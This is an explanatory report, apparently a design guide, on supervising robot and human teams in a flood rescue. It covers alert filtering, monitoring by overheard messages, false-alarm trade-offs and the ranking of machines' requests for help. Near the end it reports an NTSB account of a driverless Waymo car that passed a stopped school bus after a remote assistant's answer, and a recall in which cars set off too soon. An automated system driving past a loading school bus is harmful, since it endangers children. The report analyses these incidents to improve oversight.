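| A constraint in the plan is broken | Truck 2 has not reached the school by 14:30 |
| A standing policy is broken | A searcher is overdue and no camera is near him |
| A new opportunity appears | A footbridge that everyone thought lost is still standing |
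| An adversary acts | The river rises 20 centimetres in ten minutes |
| A future problem or opportunity looks likely | A ground robot's battery will run out before it can leave the cellar |
| The conditions for a backup plan arise | The water reaches the mark at which everyone must leave the east bank |
| The system has a fault | No drone has reported for ten seconds |
| The supervisor has asked for a report | The searchers have finished a street |

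Their adversaries include forces of nature, so the river counts as one. They keep adversaries separate because information about them is less certain. A team knows its own trucks' positions to within GPS error, but it may have to estimate the water level from one gauge and an old photograph.

Policies need their own category because a plan can change in a harmful way. When drone 5 left the school, it was following the latest plan exactly, so comparing its actions with the plan would not have triggered an alert. Triggering one would have required a rule that applied regardless of the plan, such as keeping a camera near any overdue searcher.

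The army version raised 13 types of alert, most of them based on checks of time and place. It did not warn that casualties might make a mission fail, because the network supplied no casualty data. A flood team should tell its supervisor which dangers the aid can't detect, or she may take a lack of alerts to mean that all is well.

### Reports and overheard messages

The execution assistant depends on agents that report their own positions. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an alternative, OVERSEER, which infers what a team is doing from the messages its members already send one another.

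In a test, OVERSEER monitored a simulated evacuation of civilians by 11 programs, eight of which played helicopter pilots. Regular status reports in enough detail would have required about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, and reporting only the start and end of each step would have required about 2,000. OVERSEER used only the programs' ordinary messages to one another, about 100 in total.

The system filled the gaps with knowledge of how the team worked. It had a list of the steps in the plan, their usual durations, and which ones normally produced a message. If such a message had not come, the team had probably not reached that step. The system also assumed that members with a joint task moved through the task together, so a message from one helicopter was evidence about the others.

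A simplified example from the flood shows how this works. Two searchers radio that they are entering a large building, which takes ten minutes on average. OVERSEER models the length of a step with an exponential distribution, so the probability that they have finished after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10), or 63% after ten minutes. But they always report when they finish, and the radio loses one message in ten. If nobody has heard from them after ten minutes, the probability that they have finished is

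(0.63 × 0.1) / (0.63 × 0.1 + 0.37) = 15%

After 30 minutes of silence, the same calculation gives 66%, so the software would now conclude that they had probably finished and that the radio had lost their message. The example allows for only two explanations. A monitor for people needs to include a third, that they are in trouble, perhaps because a staircase has collapsed under them, and to alert the supervisor as this becomes more likely.

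In ten runs of the evacuation, OVERSEER identified the team's current step correctly 84% of the time on average (range 72% to 97%). Monitoring each agent separately, without knowledge of how the agents worked together, was correct less than 4% of the time. Five novices who read the same messages on paper, with unlimited time, averaged about 60%. An expert did better than OVERSEER on one of three runs and worse on the other two. The expert was Kaminka, whose earlier work with those runs made this a demanding comparison.

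When Kaminka and colleagues hid a random 10% of the messages, accuracy fell by less than 8% in two runs and slightly more than 10% in a third. The third run was one of two in which more agents had crashed or stopped responding. OVERSEER had learned from successful runs when to expect messages, so its predictions were poor when agents failed. Its model was also simplified to save computation and couldn't represent one member abandoning a joint task while the others carried on. This makes it poorly suited to finding a lost searcher, though additional checks could detect many cases of abandonment.

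Robots should report their own positions, since this takes almost no effort. People should carry GPS trackers that report automatically, while software infers what they are doing from their ordinary radio messages. Requiring an announcement of every step would have multiplied message traffic by 20 in Kaminka and colleagues' team.

When the radio link is unreliable, the system can infer positions during short gaps. The screen should distinguish inferred positions from reported ones and show the time of the last contact. A longer gap should trigger an alert, because a position last confirmed ten minutes ago can look as reliable on a map as one confirmed ten seconds ago.

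### Displays that show relationships

Some problems don't show up in any one agent's reports. For example, a truck on its approved route and a searcher in the assigned street may be about to meet at a blind corner.

*Single-Operator Control of Multi-Robot Teams* (Elmaliah, 2004) tested a display that shows robots' positions relative to one another. Three Sony robot dogs walked in a triangle. The operator steered the leader, and the other two followed it using their own sensors, but they lost track of the leader if it turned too sharply or went too fast. The display drew each follower as a dot whose position showed its angle and distance from the leader. The dot grew when the robot began to lose track of the leader.

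Twenty-five novices steered the robots round three courses. On all three, the followers lost the leader less often when operators had the display than when they had only the three robots' camera views. Operators also finished the two easier courses faster with the display and the leader's camera. On the hardest course, which had two obstacles, they did best with the display and all three cameras, though they were no faster. Elmaliah suggests they needed the extra cameras to see the obstacles.

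In a second task, 19 people steered one of two robots that were pushing a bar together. With only the cameras, they finished fastest but pushed least evenly, probably because they couldn't see that one robot was getting ahead.

The flood display could draw a line from each searcher to the nearest camera and from each truck to the nearest person on foot. When drone 5 moved away, its line to the school would have stretched and then broken. But a display helps only someone who is looking at it. In *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach report an earlier trial in which an operator who had badly broken the formation several times said he had never looked at the new display. The flood supervisor was on the radio when drone 5 left, so she would have needed an alert as well.

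### When information is worth an interruption

Wilkins and colleagues define the *value of information* as how much it helps the supervisor make a decision. They distinguish this from the *value of an alert*, which is how much it helps to draw her attention to that information now, allowing for the disruption the alert causes.

A supervisor may need a piece of information without needing an immediate alert about it. The flood supervisor needs to know that truck 2 has found a new route, but the truck is stopped safely at the underpass and she is calling a man who may be in the water, so the alert can wait until she finishes the call.

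An alert can also be valuable when it repeats something the supervisor already knows. Suppose somebody told her at 14:00 that the photograph of the lane was 40 minutes old. Reminding her at 14:20 could prevent a mistake if she is about to send a truck down the lane.

News that everything is going to plan can also deserve an alert if the supervisor is waiting for it to make a decision. For example, she may need to hear that all the searchers have left the east bank before she lets a truck drive there.

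In theory, one could calculate these values from the possible decisions, their outcomes and their probabilities. Wilkins and colleagues thought this unrealistic for a battlefield, where nobody can list all the outcomes, let alone assign a number to each. They instead used rules and thresholds that users could adjust.

### A late truck, minute by minute

By default, the assistant ignores lateness of less than 30 seconds. After an alert about a team member, it suppresses alerts of the same type about the same member for 120 seconds. For alerts about the enemy, the interval is 90 seconds. An alert expires after 12 minutes, and the assistant then no longer holds back new alerts because of it. Users can also set how much worse a problem must get before the assistant repeats an alert.

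Suppose truck 2 is due at 14:30 and never arrives, and the supervisor wants another alert whenever its lateness has at least doubled since the last one. The doubling rule is invented for this example, but the other settings are the defaults.

| Time | Lateness | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 14:30:10 | 10 seconds | Nothing, because the truck is less than 30 seconds late |
| 14:30:30 | 30 seconds | Issues an alert |
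| 14:31:30 | 90 seconds | Nothing, because it issued an alert 60 seconds ago |
| 14:32:30 | 2.5 minutes | Repeats the alert |
| 14:35:00 | 5 minutes | Repeats the alert |
| 14:40:00 | 10 minutes | Repeats the alert |
| 14:50:00 | 20 minutes | Repeats the alert |
| 15:02:00 | 32 minutes | Repeats the alert because the last one has expired, although the lateness has not doubled |

The supervisor receives six alerts in 32 minutes. A program that raised one every second would have produced about 1,900.

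Expiry allows for the possibility that she has forgotten the truck after 12 minutes. But the assistant tracks what a user is aware of only by listing the alerts it has issued. If she misses the 14:30:30 alert because she is on a radio call, the assistant still won't repeat it for two minutes. For serious alerts, it would be safer to suppress repeats only after she has acknowledged the alert, though this gives her another button to press.

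The assistant also generally gives repeated alerts a lower priority. That is reasonable for a late truck but wrong for a searcher who has gone silent, because the danger to the searcher grows as the silence continues. An alert about a silent searcher should rise in priority and go to a second person if nobody acknowledges it.

*Merging* combines related alerts about several agents into one alert about their group. If a blocked street delays five searchers, the supervisor needs only one alert about it. That alert should still list all five names, because otherwise the supervisor could overlook a searcher who has a different problem, just as the squad's average position hid the missing soldier.

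*Priority* determines how an alert appears. The army version had four levels. "Flash", the highest, was generally for threats to life, such as first contact with the enemy or friendly units about to fire on each other. Lower levels generally covered threats to the plan. Alerts at different levels could differ in colour, size or sound, and when the pace was high, the assistant could show only Flash alerts.

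Alerts can also be delivered by vibration. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people watch ground and air vehicles for hazards. People rated their awareness of the situation higher when they felt a cue than when they only saw one, and their workload did not rise. A vibrating wristband might therefore suit a supervisor who is on the radio and looking at a map.

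Two types of alert needed special rules to avoid overwhelming the commander. Friendly units are often close enough to shoot each other, so an alert every time would have been useless. The assistant generally issued one only when a unit had entered another unit's assigned area and was within weapons range of it. It alerted the commander to enemy forces near a unit only when their combined strength or the distance to the closest one changed significantly. The flood team could use a similar rule for trucks, raising an alert when a truck is near a searcher and either is outside the approved area.

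### The test on a simulated battle

Wilkins and colleagues tested the assistant on a simulated operation lasting 13.5 hours. The first 12 hours followed a short script, and a detailed military simulator produced the last 90 minutes. In those 90 minutes, the Watchman received more than 45,000 events and passed 13,000 on for analysis.

The battalion commander received 78 alerts over the whole scenario, 26 of them flash alerts. All but five came in the last 90 minutes, an average of one every 74 seconds. In those 90 minutes, a company commander received 36 and a platoon leader received seven, because each had a smaller plan to follow. A flood team can limit alerts in the same way, sending the drone coordinator only those about drones.

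SRI's staff and the military experts who worked with them judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts were not worth issuing, and that none of these were flash alerts. They also judged that the assistant had caught every important situation. Alerts appeared less than two seconds after the information arrived, within the five-second limit users had asked for.

The filtering was impressive, but one alert every 74 seconds is still a lot. If each alert took 20 seconds to handle, alerts would take up more than a quarter of the flood supervisor's time. Wilkins and colleagues thought this rate was reasonable for fast-paced fighting, and chose to risk sending too many alerts rather than miss one.

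The quality of the alerts is less certain. The people who judged them, and who found that the assistant missed nothing important, had helped to build it. All the events came from a simulator or a script. Most of the agents were soldiers and vehicles, so the results provide little evidence about robots. Of the commander's 78 alerts, 33 concerned nearby enemies, but only three concerned lateness and two concerned units out of position, which are the alerts a flood team would need most. Above all, nobody measured whether the assistant helped commanders make better or faster decisions.

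### The version for robots

Wilkins and colleagues adapted the program for a small team of robots in about a week of one person's work. Each robot ran its own copy, which sent alerts both to the robot's control software and to a human. In the fully physical test, two robots searched for two others and chased them.

The robot version had its own alerts, such as "stuck", "moving away from the target point" and "no status", the last of which appeared when a robot had not reported for five seconds. A robot makes no progress while it turns round before going forward or stops to wait for a GPS signal. This normal behaviour could look like a fault, so the software had to allow time for it.

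The same event could also require an immediate alert to the robot and a delayed one to the person. If a robot lost sight of its target, its control software needed an alert immediately so it could start searching. The person needed one only if the search failed. In the flood, a drone that loses its view of a roof could try for a few seconds to find it again before alerting anyone.

The alerts helped people find hardware and software faults sooner, and Wilkins and colleagues judged that the alerts covered all the important situations. But they published no rate of false or unwanted alerts for the robots, so the figure of less than 10% applies only to the army version.

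### Predicting trouble before it happens

An alert about a missed meeting may come too late if a robot is already out of radio range. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes an aid for disaster missions in which robots can contact their supervisors only near a few beacons. The aid turns each robot's instructions into a model of what the robot will do in different circumstances. It then simulates the rest of the mission many times from the latest information and counts how often an unwanted situation occurs.

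The supervisor sets the conditions for an alert, including how likely an event must be to trigger one. She might ask for an alert if a robot has at least a 20% chance of entering a dangerous area. Other conditions in the paper include two robots failing to meet, too many robots exploring one place, and a robot wasting time by switching back and forth between two tasks.

Rare problems are expensive to find in this way. In one example, a supervisor tells a robot to help any disabled robot nearby but forgets to add "which has not been helped yet". If an attempt fails, the robot may keep trying for ever. In 20,000 ordinary simulations, the estimated probability of this was 0.00015, or three cases. The researchers then forced the events that cause the problem to happen in each simulation, and multiplied the resulting probability by the chance of those events:

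P(problem) = P(triggering events) × P(problem, given those events)

With only 500 simulations, this gave 0.00013. They estimate that ordinary simulation would need at least 14,000 to detect the problem with confidence.

Some warnings need no probabilities. A ground robot with a top speed of one metre per second can't cover five kilometres in an hour, so an aid can predict with certainty that the robot will miss a meeting that far away in an hour's time. The other predictions depend on estimates of how often robots fail and how long their tasks take, and in a flood those estimates may be little better than guesses. An alert should therefore include what would have to happen for the prediction to come true.

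### Whether alerts improve supervision

The 2019 design had no human test, but a later study from the same line of work included one. In *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance*, Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues (2024) found that alerts that assess risks and suggest tasks can help supervisors of simulated or real robot teams. The supervisors made better and faster decisions, and their missions went better.

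People who trusted automation more performed better when they had alerts. The researchers had refined the design through earlier user studies. They note that an alert system may fail to improve decisions, so the result does not apply to every aid.

An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared people who supervised search-and-rescue robots with no alarms, with every alarm, or with only the most important alarm at any moment, which was meant to reduce workload. The three groups searched equally large areas and found equally many victims, but people who saw every alarm were faster to notice robot failures and victims who came into view. The flood supervisor should therefore be able to see lower-priority alerts in a list, even if they don't interrupt her.

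Alerts also change where people look. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024), novices watched three or six simulated robots, one of which strayed from its route every five seconds. They were more likely to fixate on problems when the screen showed explicit warnings. But a supervisor who has learned to rely on warnings may be slower to spot a problem that doesn't trigger one.

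### False alarms when real dangers are rare

Wilkins and colleagues contrast their results with a 1997 study by Tsien and Fackler, in which 86% of the alarms in a children's intensive care unit were false. It is tempting to conclude that the hospital's monitors were much worse than the execution assistant, but the share of false alarms also depends on how common real dangers are:

share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

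Here *p* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alert, and *f* is the share of harmless cases that do. If a monitor catches every danger and wrongly reacts to only 0.6% of harmless readings, 86% of its alarms are false when one reading in 1,000 is dangerous, but only 5% are when one in ten is. The army test simulated a battle with many threats, which makes a low share of unwanted alerts easier to achieve. In a search where nothing happens for hours, the same assistant could do much worse.

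A team can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more real dangers or noticing them later. Suppose software checks 10,000 drone pictures, ten of which show a person in the water. If it has two settings, the one that raises fewer false alarms will usually miss more of those ten pictures or flag them later.

| Setting | People found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
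| Sensitive: reacts to 5% of empty pictures | 9 of 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Strict: reacts to 0.1% of empty pictures | 6 of 10 | 10 | 38% |

The strict setting misses four people, although it looks better on the screen. If each picture takes ten seconds to check, the sensitive setting adds 82 minutes of work and finds three more people. A rescue team should accept the extra work if it has someone to do the checking. If the pictures go to the supervisor, she loses 82 minutes that she needs for everyone else, and after a few hundred pictures of floating branches she may start dismissing them without looking. The software should send every possible find to a person whose job is to check pictures, and that person should pass the real ones to her as top-priority alerts.

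False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate. Bahodi and colleagues cite several studies in which false alarms reduced people's trust in a system. In one, by Gupta and colleagues, drivers who received more early warnings of a skid had less confidence in the system than those who received late ones, perhaps because the early warnings seemed mistaken. But a warning that comes too late is useless, so designers can't delay warnings until the danger is obvious.

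Late check-ins pose the same problem. Twelve searchers who call in every 15 minutes make 384 calls in eight hours. If 20% of the calls are more than two minutes late and 2% are more than five minutes late, a two-minute limit would produce about 77 alerts and a five-minute limit about eight. But with the longer limit, the alert for a searcher in trouble would come three minutes later.

The team can avoid much of this trade-off by starting with a response that takes little effort. After two minutes, the software could make the searcher's radio beep and ask him to press a button. If he hasn't answered after five minutes, it could alert the deputy and send a drone. Most late callers then wouldn't take up any of the deputy's time.

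Whatever limits the team chooses, its records will show false alarms more clearly than missed dangers, because an event that triggers no alert leaves no entry in the alert list. During a rehearsal, someone should therefore stage problems, such as a searcher who stops answering or a truck that leaves its lane, without telling the supervisor, and record how many the aid reports and how long it takes to report each one.

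## Handling requests for help from several machines at once

A request for help, unlike an alert, needs an answer, and the machine may stand still until the supervisor gives one. Whoever sets up the team has to decide when a machine should request help and which request the supervisor should take first when several are waiting.

### Why machines should ask

A supervisor could instead watch the machines and step in when one struggles, but a struggling machine doesn't always attract attention. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the gaze of 12 novices as each watched recordings of two robots for eight minutes. Precise handling of objects drew more of the novices' glances from one robot to the other than its share of the time would predict, while driving and idling drew fewer. One participant was bored when a robot got stuck, and looked again only when it seemed to have found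 something.

If the same holds in a flood, a supervisor could easily overlook truck 2, stopped at the underpass, while a drone is circling a roof. The evidence is limited, though. Participants had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have changed where they looked. They also had no alerts to answer and no way to intervene.

Operators also seem to want robots to ask for help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, most of the 27 participants preferred a robot that did so to one they had to watch for trouble. The preference was strongest among novices, while experienced operators were more willing to step in unprompted.

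### When a machine should ask

The simplest rule is a fixed confidence threshold, under which a machine asks whenever it is less than, say, 80% sure of its choice. This ignores what a mistake would cost and whether a person would do any better. Asking is worthwhile when

(m − h) × L > C

Here *m* is the probability that the machine's choice is wrong, *h* is the probability that the supervisor's choice would be wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong choice, and *C* is the loss from asking, including the interruption and the wait.

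Suppose a drone estimates a 70% chance that it has picked the right one of two streets to photograph first. The supervisor would be right 90% of the time, and a wrong choice wastes five minutes, so her answer saves (0.30 − 0.10) × 5 = 1 minute on average. Truck 2 estimates a 95% chance that a lane is passable. She would be right 98% of the time, and getting stranded delays the truck by 200 minutes, so her answer saves (0.05 − 0.02) × 200 = 6 minutes on average. If asking takes two minutes, the truck should ask and the drone shouldn't. A rule that machines ask whenever their confidence is below 80% would have the drone ask and the truck proceed without asking.

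A robot with low confidence also may not need help. When people remotely helped four robot arms push blocks, Hoque and colleagues found uncertainty a less useful guide to when the robots needed help than it had been in simulation. People may choose any of several equally good pushes, so a robot that learns from them can be very unsure which one to make, even though any of them would work.

A learned policy uses past missions to estimate whether help will make a difference. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) compared such a policy with a fixed rule for a robot exploring unknown ground. The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

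The researchers trained the learned policy on records of 134 simulated missions. During training, it learned to predict how well the robot would progress, both alone and after a person stepped in. The policy gained points when the robot explored new ground, and more when an alert led to help that worked. If nobody responded to an alert, the policy lost a point when the robot got going by itself and gained one when the robot stayed stuck. The finished policy sent alerts mainly when the robot was unlikely to progress alone, and in those situations it sent them more often when help was likely to work.

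Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors. Throughout each session they also had a competing task, accepting or rejecting the labels the robot had given to objects in its pictures. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a successful intervention | None | 47% | 63% |
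| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, people explored 14% more ground than with the fixed rule, received about a third fewer alerts and reported less workload. But they did not rate its alerts significantly more useful, or trust the robot more. A team that judged its request rules only by operators' opinions would have missed the improvement.

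Applying fixed thresholds to the learned policy's two predictions may provide much of the full method's benefit. In simulations with novice-like users, the robot explored 190 m² with the fixed rule, 205 m² with the thresholds and 217 m² with the learned policy, so the thresholds gave more than half of the improvement. Knowing whether help will work therefore seems to matter at least as much as learning the best moment to ask.

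The study used only one robot, so no request ever delayed another, and Jiang and colleagues leave competition between robots to future work. The policy also learned from the area explored, which doesn't measure danger to people. The flood team could let a learned policy decide when a drone asks about its route, but a truck should always ask before entering a lane where searchers are walking.

### When help makes things worse

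The formula above allows for a supervisor who is more likely to be wrong than the machine, which does happen. In *Influence of Operator Expertise*, 11 novices, 11 people with some relevant experience and five experienced operators watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers then continued the simulation from that point and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered when left alone.

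Experienced and intermediate operators improved on the robot's own performance. Novices made no significant difference on average, and some of their interventions reduced the area covered. Novices stepped in earlier, often as soon as the robot stalled, while experienced operators gave it time to free itself. Novices also placed waypoints that sent the robot on detours or, in one tunnel, into a narrow passage it couldn't handle well.

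In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this, so probably many of the others redirected a robot that was doing well.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. Just 19 people gave ratings, and five experienced operators are too few for precise comparisons. Even so, a flood team should use rehearsal results rather than confidence to choose who handles the difficult requests.

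### Three requests at once

Suppose the river rises and three requests reach the same person within a second of one another. The figures below are invented. Help counts only if it is complete by the deadline, and the loss is measured in minutes of search work.

| Request, in order of arrival | Handling time | Deadline | Loss if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 2 needs a route away from the underpass | 60 s | 180 s | 10 minutes |
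| Drone 3 can photograph one more street before its battery forces it home | 30 s | 40 s | 3 minutes |
| Ground robot 1 needs a way out of a flooding cellar | 70 s | 90 s | 40 minutes |

The supervisor could answer requests in order of arrival, take the earliest deadline first, or start with the request where each second of her time prevents the greatest loss. The last rule puts the ground robot first (40/70 = 0.57 minutes saved per second), then the truck (0.17) and then the drone (0.10).

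| Rule | Truck 2 | Drone 3 | Ground robot 1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Done at 60 s | Late, at 90 s | Late, at 160 s | 43 minutes |
| Most urgent first | Done at 160 s | Done at 30 s | Late, at 100 s | 40 minutes |
| Most valuable first | Done at 130 s | Late, at 160 s | Done at 70 s | 3 minutes |

A supervisor who answers requests in order of arrival helps the truck first only because its message arrived first. Answering the most urgent request first saves the drone's last photograph but loses the robot.

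But the most valuable request shouldn't always go first. If the cellar took ten seconds longer to flood, the robot's deadline would be 100 seconds, and handling the most urgent request first would meet all three deadlines. The value-based order would still lose three minutes. When all the requests are waiting at the start, taking the earliest deadline first meets every deadline if any order can. The order matters most when there isn't time for every request, and in that case this rule fails.

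Three requests can be handled in only six orders, so software can compare them all and suggest the best. It doesn't need precise estimates of the losses. The ground robot should still go first even if its loss were 13 times smaller. But the team should not weigh danger to people against these losses, and should put any request that concerns a searcher's safety ahead of all the others.

### Ranking a whole fleet

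The three flood requests stay the same while they wait, but in a larger fleet one robot may free itself as another gets stuck. Hoque and colleagues therefore re-ranked the whole fleet at every step in their simulations of 100 robots and ten helpers. Their best method gave first priority to robots that had failed and couldn't continue, then to those whose next action was most uncertain, and then to those most likely to fail soon. Each helper stayed with a robot for a minimum time, to avoid constant switching. A robot with a priority of zero got no help even if a helper was free.

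At first, the method left failed robots idle so that the helpers could spend their time teaching the others, which made sense because the robots shared what they learned. In a task where a robot hand turned a cube, helping failed robots first led to more failures than some other ways of prioritizing robots. The researchers suspect that each restart gave an unskilled robot another chance to drop the cube.

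This ranking suits a factory, where every stopped robot reduces output. In a flood, a robot about to drive into deep water needs help before one that has stopped on dry ground, so risk should come first. The simulations also used algorithms in place of human helpers and included no time for understanding each robot's situation. In a test with two real people and four robot arms, the best method's advantage was small.

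Dahiya and colleagues (2022) treat the choice of which robot to help as a *restless bandit* problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler can play only a few machines at once, and a restless machine, like an unattended robot, keeps changing even when nobody plays it.

One way to solve such a problem is to imagine a penalty for each minute of the operator's attention that a robot uses. The penalty that would exactly cancel the benefit of help is the robot's *Whittle index*, and the operator helps the robot with the highest index. Software can calculate each robot's index separately, so for twenty robots that can each be in five states, it has to consider only 100 individual states instead of about 95 trillion combinations. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions under which this approach applies to robots that need occasional help.

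A ranking can be used to assign helpers automatically or to advise the supervisor. Rosenfeld, Kraus and colleagues (2017) built an *advising agent* that suggests the operator's next action, and in their trials non-expert operators of robot teams performed better with its advice. The flood team should also start with advice, because the supervisor may know something the ranking leaves out, such as which searcher has a bad knee.

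### Looking for the answer while waiting

Some machines can look for an answer themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several software agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search its records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person. After asking, the agent can keep searching or working, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

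Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If *p* is the probability that they do, and *α* is the probability that one search finds an answer that is there, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, q(k) falls from 30% for the first search to 2% for the sixth. An agent with nothing else to do should keep searching while its question waits, as long as q(k) times the cost that a successful search would avoid (the person's time and the expected wait) is greater than the cost of a search. In one of the paper's examples, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

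An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one example, the probability that the person had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work was added, even though the agent followed the best possible policy. A machine that asks often may therefore be making good use of the supervisor.

The model also shows a limit of ranking requests by a score based on each task alone. Such a score can't account for how a third task changes the best order of the other two. Suppose task A is urgent and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer by searching, while task B is less urgent and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is even less urgent and which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches,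 because that agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C.

In practice, ignoring this can add little to the total cost. Choosing the wrong task first would have raised the cost by 0.6% without C and by 4% with C. To do better, Wang and colleagues calculate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the total cost of this method was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. It was 18% to 31% lower than the cost of three simple rules for asking. With 48 tasks, it was 12% lower than the cost of a policy that ignored the queue.

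They also tried the method with language-model agents that chose suppliers for four purchases. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, it saved 11% over the policy that ignored the queue, though results varied widely across the ten runs. It saved nothing when searching was expensive but the person was always available. This kind of coordination would therefore help the flood team most when the supervisor is hardest to reach. While truck 2 waits for her, it could look for a newer photograph of the lane and withdraw its request if the picture shows deep water.

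The model assumes that the person always answers correctly. A real supervisor answers in seconds about a place she can't see directly, so the quality of her answer depends on what the request contains.

### What a request must contain

A request needs five parts. The table shows how truck 2 could have asked about the lane.

| Part | Truck 2's request |
|---|---|
| The scene | A live picture of the lane's entrance, the photograph of the rest marked "60 minutes old", and the positions of the two searchers |
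| The machine's own evidence | "No water in the first 40 metres. Beyond that, only the old photograph. 70% sure the lane is dry" |
| What it will do next | "If you approve, I drive down the lane at 10 km/h. If you refuse, I stay here" |
| The time left | "Safe here for three minutes" |
| The cost of a wrong answer | "A wrong yes could strand me or injure a searcher. A wrong no costs ten minutes" |

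The evidence lets the supervisor notice when her own impression conflicts with the machine's assessment. The request states the next action because she may otherwise think she is describing a picture when she is giving permission to drive. The time left and how serious a mistake would be tell her how carefully to look, and the software needs both to rank the requests. The time left also determines how long the truck can wait if nobody answers.

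Each request should be about one thing and include "I can't tell" as a possible answer. It should also be short, because time spent reading it delays the other machines. The question and the next action can go in large type, with the other details beside the picture.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, which may change, of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".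 The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The NTSB has not established why the assistant answered "No". Its account leaves open what the assistant could see and the confidence level of the car's software, so it is too early to blame the assistant, the picture or the software.

The question combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. "Are any red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" would have been clearer. The quoted wording also omits that the car would drive on after a "No" and that a wrong "No" could endanger a child, though the assistant's screen or training may have covered both. The assistant probably had enough time, since the car was standing still and a longer look would have done little more than delay the traffic behind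 it.

Should the car have kept its own evidence in play after the answer? Suppose that its sensors had made it 90% likely that the signals were active. Suppose also that assistants wrongly answer "No" for 5% of buses with active signals, and rightly answer "No" for 95% of the rest. These figures are invented. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

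A car shouldn't pass a school bus on those odds. Even if the sensors' confidence had been only 50%, the probability would still be 5%, which is too high when the car could wait a minute instead.

The car can use an answer without treating it as final. Ignoring the answer would make asking pointless, and cars that refuse correct answers would block streets, as waiting Waymo cars did during the San Francisco power failure. But if the car's cameras still detect flashing red lights after a "No", it can stay where it is and send the question to a second person with the lights marked in the picture. Waymo describes its assistants' answers as advice that a car may reject, so this check would fit its account of the system.

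An earlier fault also involved cars that stopped correctly and then set off too soon. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, some cars drove on because the software had concluded that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025, two months before the Austin incident. Nothing published so far shows that the two had the same cause, but in both, the car had a good reason to stay stopped and other information outweighed it.

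The official findings are still incomplete. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the NTSB investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report may not appear until early 2027. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA opened a query on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

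Besides improving requests, operators can reduce their number by keeping machines out of situations that prompt them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from school buses. He does not guess at the cause of the incidents, but cars that stayed away from loading buses would not need to ask for help with them.

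The flood team can apply the same reasoning to truck 2. If the supervisor approves the lane while the truck's camera shows water, the truck should stay where it is and send her the picture with the water marked. She can still order it to go, but only after she has seen the conflict and confirmed the order.

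## Deciding who acts when the supervisor has not answered in time

Truck 2 can wait at the underpass for an answer because a three-minute delay does little harm. Many decisions have tighter deadlines, and whoever sets up the team has to choose beforehand what each machine does if the supervisor has not answered by the deadline.

### Six arrangements and what silence causes

| Arrangement | What silence causes | Who answers for the result |
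|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | Nothing happens, while the cost of delay grows | The supervisor if she had time to answer; otherwise whoever set her workload |
| Act unless vetoed | The machine acts as though she had agreed | The supervisor if she had time to judge the case; otherwise whoever set the countdown |
| Ask, then act alone after a set time | The machine makes its own choice | Whoever set the limit and let the machine decide |
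| Pass the question to another person | The deputy gets the question | The deputy, once he has accepted it |
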